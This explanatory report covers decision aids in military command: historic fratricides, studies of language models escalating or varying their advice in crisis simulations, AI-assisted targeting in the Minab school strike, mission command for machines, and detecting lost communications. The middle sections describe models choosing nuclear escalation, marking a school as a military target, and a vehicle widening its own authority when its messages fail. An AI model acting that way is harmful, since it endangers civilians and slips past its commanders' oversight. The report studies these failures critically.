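On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The captain fired about seven minutes after take-off. The official US investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system with what the crew remembered and reported.

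The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily within a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. But one operator read a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and others reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The investigators thought the military code probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the identification equipment set to that location as the airliner flew away. They found no similar explanation in the recordings for the reported descent.

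The investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the captain acknowledged this. But once the crew expected an attack, they interpreted new information to fit that expectation. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that later investigations, including one by Newsweek, also blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

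The display made the error easier to miss. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so crew members had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The published investigation recommended looking into a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. That would have let the captain check the spoken reports directly, although a crew convinced it was under attack might have misread the screen too.

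### The Patriot losses, 2003

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system also sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer, but got no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

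The board criticised the classification criteria as too broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile, not just the threat expected from Iraq. It also found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. Degraded communications also contributed, because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew therefore depended on a relay through another battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

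On 2 April 2003 Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

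The task force also pointed out how rare real missiles were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. A classifier that recognised every missile and mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile would have raised 50 alarms, 41 of them for friendly aircraft. Displaying "99.9% accurate" beside each alarm would correctly describe the classifier's performance on aircraft but badly mislead the operator, who needs to know how often such an alarm turns out to be a missile.

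The Vincennes crew would have done better to rely on the recorded altitude, and the Patriot crews to doubt the classification. Neither a general instruction to trust the system more nor one to trust it less would have prevented all three losses. Displaying measurements separately from the conclusions drawn from them would help more. Altitude, speed and the lack of a reply are measurements, while "missile" is a conclusion that may be wrong even if every measurement is right.

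### Advice from language models

Decision aids built on language models can give fluent explanations, but these are also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The same model can also give different advice when a question is repeated. Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth measured this in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, first released in 2024. They asked five models for written recommendations in a simulated crisis and scored how much the answers differed in meaning. All five were inconsistent, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could also change the advice.

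Recommendations also depend on which model produces them. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Some models recommended escalation considerably more often than others. All showed some bias by country, often recommending less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A commander who sees one recommendation from one model could not detect either pattern.

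In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of the 21 games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never chose to accommodate an opponent or withdraw. Because the models played leaders in a game designed around nuclear escalation, the results don't show how likely a model advising a real staff would be to recommend a nuclear strike. Newer models have also replaced the three tested.

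*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. The models' choices also depended on whether they decided directly or first simulated a discussion among the players. A staff officer might take a simulated debate as evidence of careful thought, when it may only have changed the answer.

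In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals asked several newer models to identify military targets in satellite photographs of Minab in southern Iran, where an American strike had hit a school in February. Vals counted how often the models marked a point or box that covered the school. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate, marking the school in 69% of trials when told that the images were real and in 72% when told that they came from a video game.

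The photographs dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed a wall between the school and the neighbouring military compound, so old imagery can't explain the errors. But Vals simplified the task and counted any box that covered the school, which could include a box drawn too large around the compound. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said current frontier systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The test does not show that Claude or any other model contributed to the real strike.

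If a model mentions the school 69% of the time, a commander who asked once would have roughly a three in ten chance of getting an answer that left it out. An aid could put the same question to the model several times and show the commander how much the answers vary. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time, so agreement would not prove the answer right. The model's stated confidence deserves the same caution until someone has checked it against a record of right and wrong answers.

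### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. UN and Iranian officials put the dead at 168 or more. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although its military investigators preliminarily concluded that American forces probably carried out the strike.

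Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Centcom, the US command that ran the campaign, confirmed in March that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped his forces sift data, as Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reports. AI's role at Minab is less certain. The Pentagon has not published the findings of its internal investigation, and the most detailed account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg about it.

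Those officials traced the mistake to a record that had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years earlier. An analyst had noticed changes there by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. The officials also said that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. They did not explain why those personnel expected this.

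This account places Maven in the process that led to the strike, but it doesn't establish that AI chose the school independently. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* gives the same caution. The account also doesn't identify which component of Maven ranked the site or whether a language model was involved. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

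The age of the images is also unclear. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. That imagery would date from about 2019, but Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images found that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 showed painted walls and play markings. Either the dates are imprecise or the changes were hard to recognise in the imagery the officials had.

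Other safeguards had weakened. Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon had cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that no member of such a team reviewed the site. They could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake. A date beside the classification and a link to the analyst's note would have given reviewers a specific reason to look again. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks intelligence for inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work.

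Critics discussed these problems at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, all from universities, research institutes or human rights groups. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports their testimony. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person pressing it may lack the time, information or ability to challenge the recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that the military has limited ways to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting of civilians.

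The witnesses did not treat AI as the only cause of such mistakes. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said it could also help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, which might have helped at Minab. He wanted the Pentagon to check after strikes whether its systems had identified targets accurately. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can make such errors faster.

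Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring that "we follow the law and humans make decisions," according to Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Cooper has also said that humans keep final authority over what to strike and when. A Pentagon official said in October that the Minab investigation was continuing and there was nothing new to announce, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg had described it as all but complete for months.

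Hegseth's statement and Mysyshyn's criticism could both be true, because a person may have made the final decision on the Minab strike with no indication that the record was years out of date. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

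## Giving instructions that hold when contact is lost

An ambulance commander can prepare for losing radio contact by specifying beforehand what the decision aid may do without approval. Armies had to prepare people this way long before they had computers. Most Western armies now do it through mission command, in which superiors state an operation's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve that purpose within those limits.

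### Mission command

Mission command comes from the Prussian idea of *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics. *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) attributes it to the period's communications, which made it unrealistic to send explicit orders throughout a battle. Moltke also expected detailed orders to go out of date. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes his remark that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. It also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where the British used a detailed, phased plan and came close to disaster.

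Suppose the commander had left a sergeant in charge of the ambulances with the order "get the wounded to the post before dark, and always be able to answer another call". If the radio failed and artillery filled the northern road, the sergeant could find another route without asking. The order gives the result and the reason for it, so it still makes sense after the situation changes.

American joint doctrine recommends mission command for units that have lost contact with their superiors, and tells them to "carry out last mission orders". NATO has made mission command its overarching command philosophy, though its members practise it differently and disagree about how much a superior should hand down. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an essay on AI and command, objects to the common formula "centralised planning and decentralised execution",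 because even the Russian approach leaves execution to subordinates. It argues that superiors should hand down only their intent. By that standard, an ambulance aid that only carried out a fixed plan would not be under mission command.

### Which principles a machine can meet

US Army doctrine lists seven principles of mission command. Bunker (2020), in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, started from the view that mission command is meant only for people commanding people, and asked which of the principles a machine could meet. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, reassessed every principle except competence, which Bunker had already accepted, and reached a different answer on four of the six.

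| Principle | Meaning | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Confidence in both directions | No | No |
| Shared understanding | A common view of the problem, the purpose and the risks | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Purpose, method and desired end state | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | The result to achieve, without the steps | Yes and no | Yes |
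| Disciplined initiative | Independent action within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Weighing risks and acting despite them | Yes | Yes |

According to Viher's (2020) review, Bunker ruled out trust because he considers it an emotional bond that grows through shared experience. Hepworth and colleagues agree that the machine can't trust anyone, but think that a commander's confidence in the machine may be enough. The Forge's *Autonomous Systems Auftragstaktik and Governance* adds that trust between soldiers also depends on systems of governance. A commander trusts an unfamiliar medic partly because the army has trained and qualified them, and a record of tests could similarly give the commander some confidence in a decision aid.

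Bunker thought machines could follow the logic of a situation but not its moral side. Hepworth and colleagues argue that people and machines can share an understanding, since software can hold a working model of the mission, its limits and the commander's intent. Their claim is hard to test because, as they admit, researchers have measured only how well people understand machines, and nobody has defined what understanding means on the machine's side.

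Bunker thought machines could handle intent, orders and initiative only in mathematically well-defined problems. He expected their decisions to become much worse than people's as situations grew more complex. For example, matching three ambulances to two collection points is well defined, but deciding whether a frightened driver's report justifies abandoning one of the points is not.

Hepworth and colleagues attribute their more favourable answers to recent advances in AI and to their reading of the research. Language models can now turn a spoken order into a plan, which was much harder in 2020. But in the crisis simulations described earlier, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could change a model's advice, and orders that mean the same thing should produce the same result.

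Both papers accept that machines can handle risk because they can calculate the odds of different outcomes. A person still has to decide how much danger to a driver is acceptable to make a casualty's journey faster.

### Meaningful human command

Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command", and Hepworth and colleagues developed it into an alternative to meaningful human control, which they define as a person directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene. Jamming can make such oversight impossible, and relying on an unbroken link gives the enemy a target. Under their proposal, the commander would state the intent and limits, and the machine would act within them without constant supervision. Whether this would satisfy the law is disputed.

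An invented evacuation illustrates the proposal. A wounded soldier needs surgery, but anti-aircraft missiles keep helicopters away, so the commander sends the soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time.

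A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without hearing back. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

The commander in this story never said what to do if a message failed to arrive. The software reasoned from the purpose instead, as a good sergeant might, and the writers gave the story a good outcome. The same decision could have ended badly if the commander had set the 5% limit because engineers had cleared mines only near the track. The vehicle could not tell whether the limit protected the timetable or the casualty. Hepworth and colleagues use the story to support their revised verdicts, but it shows only what they hope such a machine would do.

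Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, would leave the judgement to a person on the spot. In Visser's hypothetical, two F-35A pilots lose contact on their way to a planned strike. They check the software's updates against the commander's intent and the limits they learned before take-off, then decide to continue. A medic who approves each dispatch, as suggested earlier, could make that judgement at the medical post, but an uncrewed vehicle alone on a forest track has nobody with it to do so.

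### Turning intent into instructions

A 2017 U.S. Army article distinguishes three ways to command a machine. In command by directive, a person controls every step, as with a joystick-operated bomb-disposal robot, which requires a fast, reliable link. In command by plan, the person gives the machine specific tasks, such as driving to points on a map, and the software works out how to avoid obstacles. In command by intent, the machine receives only an objective, such as securing an area, and must work out the tasks itself.

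A delegation is the written statement of what an algorithm may do without further approval, and it combines a plan with some intent. It begins with a purpose, such as "save lives". Software can't compare two journeys by that purpose directly, so someone has to turn it into a quantity the software can calculate.

Suppose the post has one free ambulance that carries two people, and each round trip takes 30 minutes. Two lightly wounded soldiers are waiting in the north and one heavily bleeding soldier in the south. If the ambulance goes north first, the three soldiers wait a total of 120 minutes (30 + 30 + 60). If it goes south first, they wait 150 minutes (30 + 60 + 60). A decision aid that minimises total waiting time will leave the bleeding soldier until last. If each minute of that soldier's wait counts *w* times as much as anyone else's, going north first scores 60 + 60*w* and going south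 first scores 120 + 30*w*. The aid goes south first only when *w* is greater than 2. The commander would probably never consciously choose such a number, so a designer should show the commander which journeys each value of *w* produces and ask whether they are acceptable.

The delegation also needs lists of permitted and forbidden actions, and a rule for anything on neither list. Devitt points out that commanders are responsible for what a machine fails to do as well as for what it does. She asks whether an uncrewed vessel should help a stranded boat if that would reveal its own position. An instruction that covers only the vessel's surveillance does not settle this question.

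Limits of area, time and resources are easier to write as numbers, but whoever writes them has to define what counts towards them. In the invented evacuation, the vehicle also slowed to raise less dust, which added 2–3% to the journey. The commander's 5% limit applied to detours, so it isn't clear whether the slower driving should have counted. Two detours of 4% could also each stay within the limit but together add 8%.

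If two aims may conflict, the commander has to rank them in advance, as the commander in the story did with concealment and speed. A delegation should also expire, because the situation the commander wrote it for keeps changing. It should name a person who takes over if the commander is unreachable. That person has to know about the job and be reachable by the machine over a link that still works.

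Devitt proposes putting such instructions in an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Her indicative list of contents covers the machine, the conditions it can work in, its permitted missions, legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It also includes who is accountable for each function, safety procedures, recovery of a damaged machine, and records for later review. The list has no separate entry for an expiry time or a successor, although Devitt intends each directive to cover a specified period.

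The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, technical experts and experienced operators. They would run scenarios in simulation, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow the decisions. Devitt compares this with informed consent in medicine. A commander who has only some of the relevant facts about a system can't properly take responsibility for it.

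Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison is also a warning. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but much evidence suggests that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and an earlier conversation rarely covers what happens. She replies that an autonomous system, unlike a dying patient, can have a restricted set of functions, so planning for some of them may be possible.

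### Playbooks

A commander may not have time to write new instructions before every operation. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to prepare them in advance, based on a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a play without explaining each player's part, because the players have already learned it and know how much freedom it gives them.

*A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) describes instructing robots through plays, which are stored plans of coordinated actions. A person picks a play, adjusts its settings and orders the robots to carry it out. If something unusual happens, the person can give one robot a different task while the others continue. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) had earlier applied the idea to teams of uncrewed vehicles.

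*Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, by Miller and Parasuraman, argues that for this to succeed, the person and the machine need to share a breakdown of the work. "Clear the northern point" might break down into choosing vehicles, choosing a route, ordering departure and confirming arrival. The commander could delegate all of these tasks or keep the choice of route. Miller and Parasuraman therefore treat a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions for particular tasks, like the earlier table of ambulance decisions, rather than a single number for the whole system.

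They also prefer that a person adjust the automation, rather than the automation adjusting itself. The vehicle in the invented evacuation gave itself more freedom when its message failed, just as the commander lost the ability to object.

For the ambulances, one play might clear a single collection point and another might serve both in turn. The commander could then send "serve both, hold one, until six o'clock", which is short enough for a poor radio link. If the link failed a minute later, the aid would already have its play and the commander would know which one it was. But a play can cover only situations that someone foresaw when writing the book.

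*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, reports that one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft in trials under DARPA's CODE programme, including with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Its brief account doesn't cover how often the aircraft did what the commander would have wanted.

### A delegation for the ambulances

The commander could leave the following instructions with the aid before the radio fails.

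| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Bring the wounded from the two collection points to the post, and stay ready for the next call. |
| When it applies | Only while the aid has no radio link to me. |
| Permitted | Assign ambulances to the northern or southern point and tell their drivers to leave. |
| Forbidden | Sending an ambulance anywhere else; acting on a casualty report more than 30 minutes old; overruling a driver who turns back. |
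| Resources | Keep one ambulance at the post at all times. |
| Priorities | Send each free ambulance to the most urgent casualty still waiting for one. If several are equally urgent, choose the one who has waited longest. |
| Expiry | Stop sending ambulances four hours after the link fails, or when I reply, if that is sooner. After that, only propose. |
| Successor | The senior medic at the post may stop any dispatch. |
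| Records | Log every dispatch and the reports behind it, and send me the log when the link returns. |

The commander and the designers would still have to agree on what counts as a lost link and how certain the aid must be before it acts. The rest of the instruction is clear enough for a programmer to implement and a medic to read in a minute. If the northern point reports four wounded and the southern point one, the aid can send two ambulances, keep one back and work out who goes first.

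Suppose the radio fails and shelling reaches the northern point. The medics there move their four wounded to a bridge east of the post, where two more soldiers are already waiting, and open a third collection point. The southern point has no casualties. The last report from the north is 20 minutes old and still lists four wounded there. A truck driver brings the news to the post, and a medic types it into the aid as a note, but the note changes nothing because the software has no entry for a third point.

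The aid sends two ambulances north, towards the shelling and an abandoned collection point. Six people at the bridge get no ambulance. The aid has followed every instruction, because the report is recent enough, the destination is on the list and one vehicle remains at the post.

The medic may notice and stop the dispatch. That keeps the drivers away from the shelling, but all three ambulances then sit at the post, because the medic is allowed to stop journeys and not to order new ones. Nobody can use the reserve, even for the kind of call the commander held it back for, because the instruction was to keep an ambulance "at all times".

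The commander could have allowed the aid to collect wounded anywhere within five kilometres. That would have got ambulances to the bridge, but it would also have let a mistaken or falsified report send them anywhere in that area, including towards the enemy.

A better fix would let the senior medic approve journeys to new places, one at a time, and release the reserve. The medic can ask the truck driver whether the bridge is under fire, which the aid can't do. As before, this takes the medic's time away from patients and doesn't replace news from headquarters. The commander should also tell the aid to suspend journeys to a collection point if someone at the post reports that it has moved. That rule would have kept the ambulances from going north, but the next surprise may not involve a collection point.

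### Detailed limits and broad intent

Detailed limits make a machine more predictable to people who can't talk to it. A commander who remembers the delegation can work out roughly where the ambulances are, and the medics at each collection point know whether to expect one. Detailed limits also help after a mistake, because, Devitt argues, reviewers could compare the machine's actions with its directive. In the case of the bridge, they would find that the software had followed its instructions, which were at fault. If the commander had told the aid only to "look after the wounded", reviewers would find it harder to tell a bad order from a bad interpretation.

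Hepworth and colleagues would place accountability in the whole unit, through its existing rules and chain of command, and leave the machine more room to adapt. Events like the move to the bridge are the best argument for this approach. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, goes much further, predicting that any military that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. His prediction depends on AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, but if contact is lost, even such an AI would be missing new information from headquarters, such as a road closure.

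The disagreement is about how well a machine judges situations that its instructions don't cover. Broad intent is most useful in those situations, but Bunker also expects machines to do worst in them. Neither his paper nor the one by Hepworth and colleagues offers an experiment that would settle the question, though according to Viher, Bunker recommended simulations, exercises and wargames to investigate it.

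For now, the right level of control depends on the task. Hill and Niemi think that US forces have come to treat decentralised command as a goal in itself, and propose choosing the level of control to suit the circumstances. In their account, strategic risk, complex problems and a small number of operations favour control from above. Speed, poor communications, a need to adapt and local information that is hard to transmit favour control from below.

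Their factors concern human officers but apply fairly well to software. Detailed limits suit actions that nobody can undo, such as firing a weapon, and tasks where other units need to know what the machine will do. Broad intent suits long outages when waiting does more harm than most mistakes would, if the machine can sense the changes that matter. By these standards, the ambulance commander could let the aid choose vehicles but tightly limit where it may send them.

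Hill and Niemi also expect automated units on the battlefield to shift control to senior commanders, because a junior officer couldn't intervene fast enough to improve on what the machines were doing. Senior commanders would then write more of the instructions. They would know more about other units' need for the ambulances, but they would be further from the truck driver who knows about the bridge.

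## Recognising when contact is lost and when it is restored

The ambulance commander's delegation applies only while the aid has no radio link to the commander, so the aid needs one test for when the link is lost and another for when it is restored. In *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*, Chan, Santry and Hawkins (2025) describe a sequence in which a unit detects the break, judges whether the damage is reversible or lasting, reconnects, and then resynchronises the data that each side changed in the meantime. Their paper is conceptual and reports no measurements.

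Soldiers often don't realise that their handheld radios are impaired, according to Chan and colleagues. A radio that has stopped receiving sounds much like one on a quiet channel. Computer networks deal with this problem by having each side send a short "heartbeat" signal at regular intervals, even when there is nothing to report.

### Telling the failures apart

A heartbeat can carry a serial number, the time it was sent and the serial number of the last heartbeat received from the other side. With these three items, the aid's software can distinguish between most of the ways a link degrades.

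| Failure | What reaches the aid | How the software can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Every heartbeat, but late | The sending times are old |
| Low capacity | Heartbeats on time, longer messages late or incomplete | Delay grows with the length of the message |
| Intermittency | Some heartbeats, with gaps | Serial numbers are missing |
| One-way loss, from the aid to the commander | Heartbeats as usual | They stop acknowledging the aid's latest numbers |
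| Falsified messages | Messages that may look normal | A message fails a check on its sender or repeats an old number |
| Total loss | Nothing | Heartbeats are overdue |

Some of these signs appear late. *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity*, a 2019 paper, counts losses by the serial numbers missing at the receiver. A gap in the numbers shows only when a later signal arrives, so until then an intermittent link looks the same as a dead one.

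The aid can easily recognise one-way loss only when the post's outgoing messages are being lost. If the post has sent heartbeats up to number 220 and the commander's heartbeats still acknowledge number 212, the post's messages are not arriving. If the commander's messages are being lost, the aid receives nothing and cannot determine whether its own reports are getting through. It may be worth sending them anyway, unless the transmissions would reveal the post's position.

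### Why silence does not reveal its cause

If the last heartbeat signal from a commander arrived at 14:20 and none has followed, the aid's record does not show why. The commander may be behind a hill, have a flat battery, be observing radio silence or be dead. An enemy may be jamming the channel, or the receiver at the post may have failed.

Other measurements can narrow the possibilities. Xu, Trappe and colleagues (2005), in *The Feasibility of Launching and Detecting Jamming Attacks in Wireless Networks*, tried four kinds of jammer on small wireless sensors and found that no single measurement reliably detected them. The share of messages that got through could distinguish jamming from heavy traffic, but not from a radio that had moved away. One of their solutions was to check that share against signal strength. If few messages get through despite a strong signal, that suggests jamming.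 If the signal is also weak, that suggests distance or a failed transmitter, but it doesn't show whether a hill is in the way, the battery is flat or the commander is dead.

The aid can also check whether anyone else has heard from the commander. *Lifeguard* (2017) describes a method for groups of computers that monitor one another, in which the fault may lie with the computer that is listening. A computer that stops hearing from another begins with a long timeout, the period of silence it allows before declaring a failure. It shortens the timeout as other computers independently report the same silence:

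timeout = Max − (Max − Min) × log(C + 1) / log(K + 1)

Here C is the number of independent reports so far, and K is the number needed to reach the minimum timeout. If the timeout ranges from three minutes down to one and K is 3, one report cuts it to two minutes and three reports cut it to one. At the medical post, the reports could come from the ambulances' radios and the two collection points. If the post can't hear any of them either, its own radio is a likely cause. But a single jammer could cut everyone off from the commander, so matching reports show only that the commander is out of reach.

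Software should treat planned silence differently from an unexpected loss of contact. Chan and colleagues give the examples of a unit that cuts its links to stay hidden and a drone that flies behind a mountain. If the commander has said "off the air until 15:00", the software should start its timeout at 15:00, and the authority delegated to it should already cover the gap.

### Choosing a timeout

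A short timeout detects real outages quickly but produces more false alarms. Suppose the commander's radio sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and each heartbeat independently has a 20% chance of going missing. The designer might have the software declare the link lost after three misses in a row.

A false alarm begins when one heartbeat arrives and the next three are lost. If each heartbeat independently has a 20% chance of being lost, the probability of that sequence is 0.8 × 0.2³, or 0.0064. With 360 heartbeats an hour, this happens about 2.3 times an hour. If the software waits for six misses, the probability falls to 0.8 × 0.2⁶, or about one false alarm every 54 hours, but the software takes another 30 seconds to recognise a real outage.

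For the ambulances, the extra 30 seconds is worth waiting because it is short compared with a 30-minute round trip. If three missed heartbeats were enough, the aid would be allowed to act alone about 18 times in an eight-hour shift while the link was still working. Most of these false alarms would end with the next heartbeat ten seconds later, but an ambulance could leave in that time. The extra delay matters more for a vehicle that a person is steering by radio, because at 54 kilometres an hour it travels 450 metres in 30 seconds.

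A fixed timeout also can't adapt to a link that gets slower or busier, as *Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (2009) points out. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (2026) compares detectors that address this. One uses recent history to estimate when the next heartbeat should arrive, then adds a safety margin. Others, known as accrual detectors, replace the yes-or-no answer with a level of suspicion that rises the longer no heartbeat arrives.

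The best-known accrual detector calculates φ = −log₁₀ P, where P is the estimated probability that a working link would take even longer to deliver its next heartbeat. P is one in ten at φ = 1 and one in a thousand at φ = 3. A designer could have the aid warn the medics and try another radio at a low φ, then start the delegation at a higher one. However, the detector estimates P from past heartbeats, which are a poor guide when a jammer has just switched on.

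### Jamming and losses in bursts

Jamming invalidates the calculation because it makes losses cluster. Engineers often represent this clustering with the Gilbert-Elliott model, which in its simplest form has a good state in which every signal arrives and a bad state in which none does. At each signal, the link moves from good to bad with probability *p* and from bad to good with probability *r*. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) gives the resulting loss rate as *p*/(*p* + *r*) and the average length of a burst of losses as 1/*r* signals.

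With *p* at 5% and *r* at 20%, the link still loses 20% of heartbeats, but in bursts that average five heartbeats, or 50 seconds. The link works for an average of 200 seconds between bursts, so there are 14.4 bursts an hour on average. The chance of a burst lasting at least *k* heartbeats is 0.8 to the power *k* − 1.

| Misses before declaring a lost link | Time to declare it | Alarms with independent losses | Alarms with bursts |
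|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 seconds | 2.3 an hour | 9.2 an hour |
| 6 | 1 minute | One in 54 hours | 4.7 an hour |
| 31 | 5 minutes 10 seconds | Practically none | One in 56 hours |

The same average loss therefore produces 256 times as many alarms after six misses. In this model, waiting also doesn't help predict when a burst will end. After six misses, the next heartbeat to get through is still 50 seconds away on average, the same as after the first.

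Some of these alarms mark real losses of contact, since nothing gets through during a burst. They are still false alarms if the designer wants the aid to act alone only in longer outages, which is reasonable when a dispatch can usually wait a minute. The designer should therefore base the alarm threshold on how long an outage can last before waiting does harm, rather than on a count of missed heartbeats.

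Sending more heartbeats reduces false alarms much less than a calculation that assumes independent losses would suggest. *AllConcur* (2016) finds that longer timeouts and more frequent heartbeats both improve accuracy when delays follow a known pattern. If the commander's radio sent a heartbeat every five seconds and the aid still waited a minute before treating contact as lost, 12 heartbeats in a row would have to go missing, and independent losses would cause a false alarm about once in 48 years. But a jammer that ran for just over a minute would cause one every time, and an enemy who knew the timeout could trigger the fallback deliberately.

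Whether losses are independent depends on the spacing of the signals. *Exploiting the Path Propagation Time Differences in Multipath Transmission with FEC* (2009) notes that losses on the same path are much burstier when signals are 5 milliseconds apart than when they are 100 milliseconds apart. Brief interference can fall between heartbeats sent ten seconds apart, so the calculation that assumes independent losses is a fair approximation on an ordinary day. It is a poor one during jamming that lasts for minutes, because the jamming spans many heartbeats.

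### PACE plans

A military unit that loses one radio may still have contact by other means. Units prepare for such losses with a PACE plan, which lists four means of communication. *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (Sledjeski and Bristow, 2025), a paper on emergency management and infrastructure, describes the primary means as the best and intended one, and the alternate as another common but less good one. The contingency means may be slower or less reliable but can do the job, and the emergency means is the last resort.

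The ambulance commander's four means of contact might be a radio, a satellite phone, a relay through a neighbouring unit, and a note carried by a driver. The delegation should then apply only when none of them can reach the commander in time. It currently mentions only the radio, so the aid could start acting alone while the commander could still be reached by satellite phone.

The four means can also fail together. Sledjeski and Bristow report that Hurricane Helene put 74% of mobile phone sites in western North Carolina out of action in 2024. The state's backup radio network also had trouble, because debris kept crews from refuelling all the generators at its towers. The medical post would have the same weakness if its radio and satellite phone charged from one generator.

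In an exercise at the US Army's National Training Center in early 2024, a failed network component left III Armored Corps without voice or data links to a division for four days. In *PACE on Paper, Silence on the Gun Line*, Bradley and Almanza (2026), both officers in the corps, blame such failures partly on plans that treat all four means of communication (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency) as parts of a single network. Units also practise too little with their backups, and a corps may even include a radio in its plan that its divisions haven't received yet.

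Lieutenant General Matthew McFarlane, who commands the Army's I Corps, calls traditional PACE plans "dead". Breaking Defense's *Picking up the PACE* (2026) reports his argument that working down a list by hand is useless when an enemy jams several bands at once. He wants software to split messages across different routes simultaneously. The article gives no test results for this approach.

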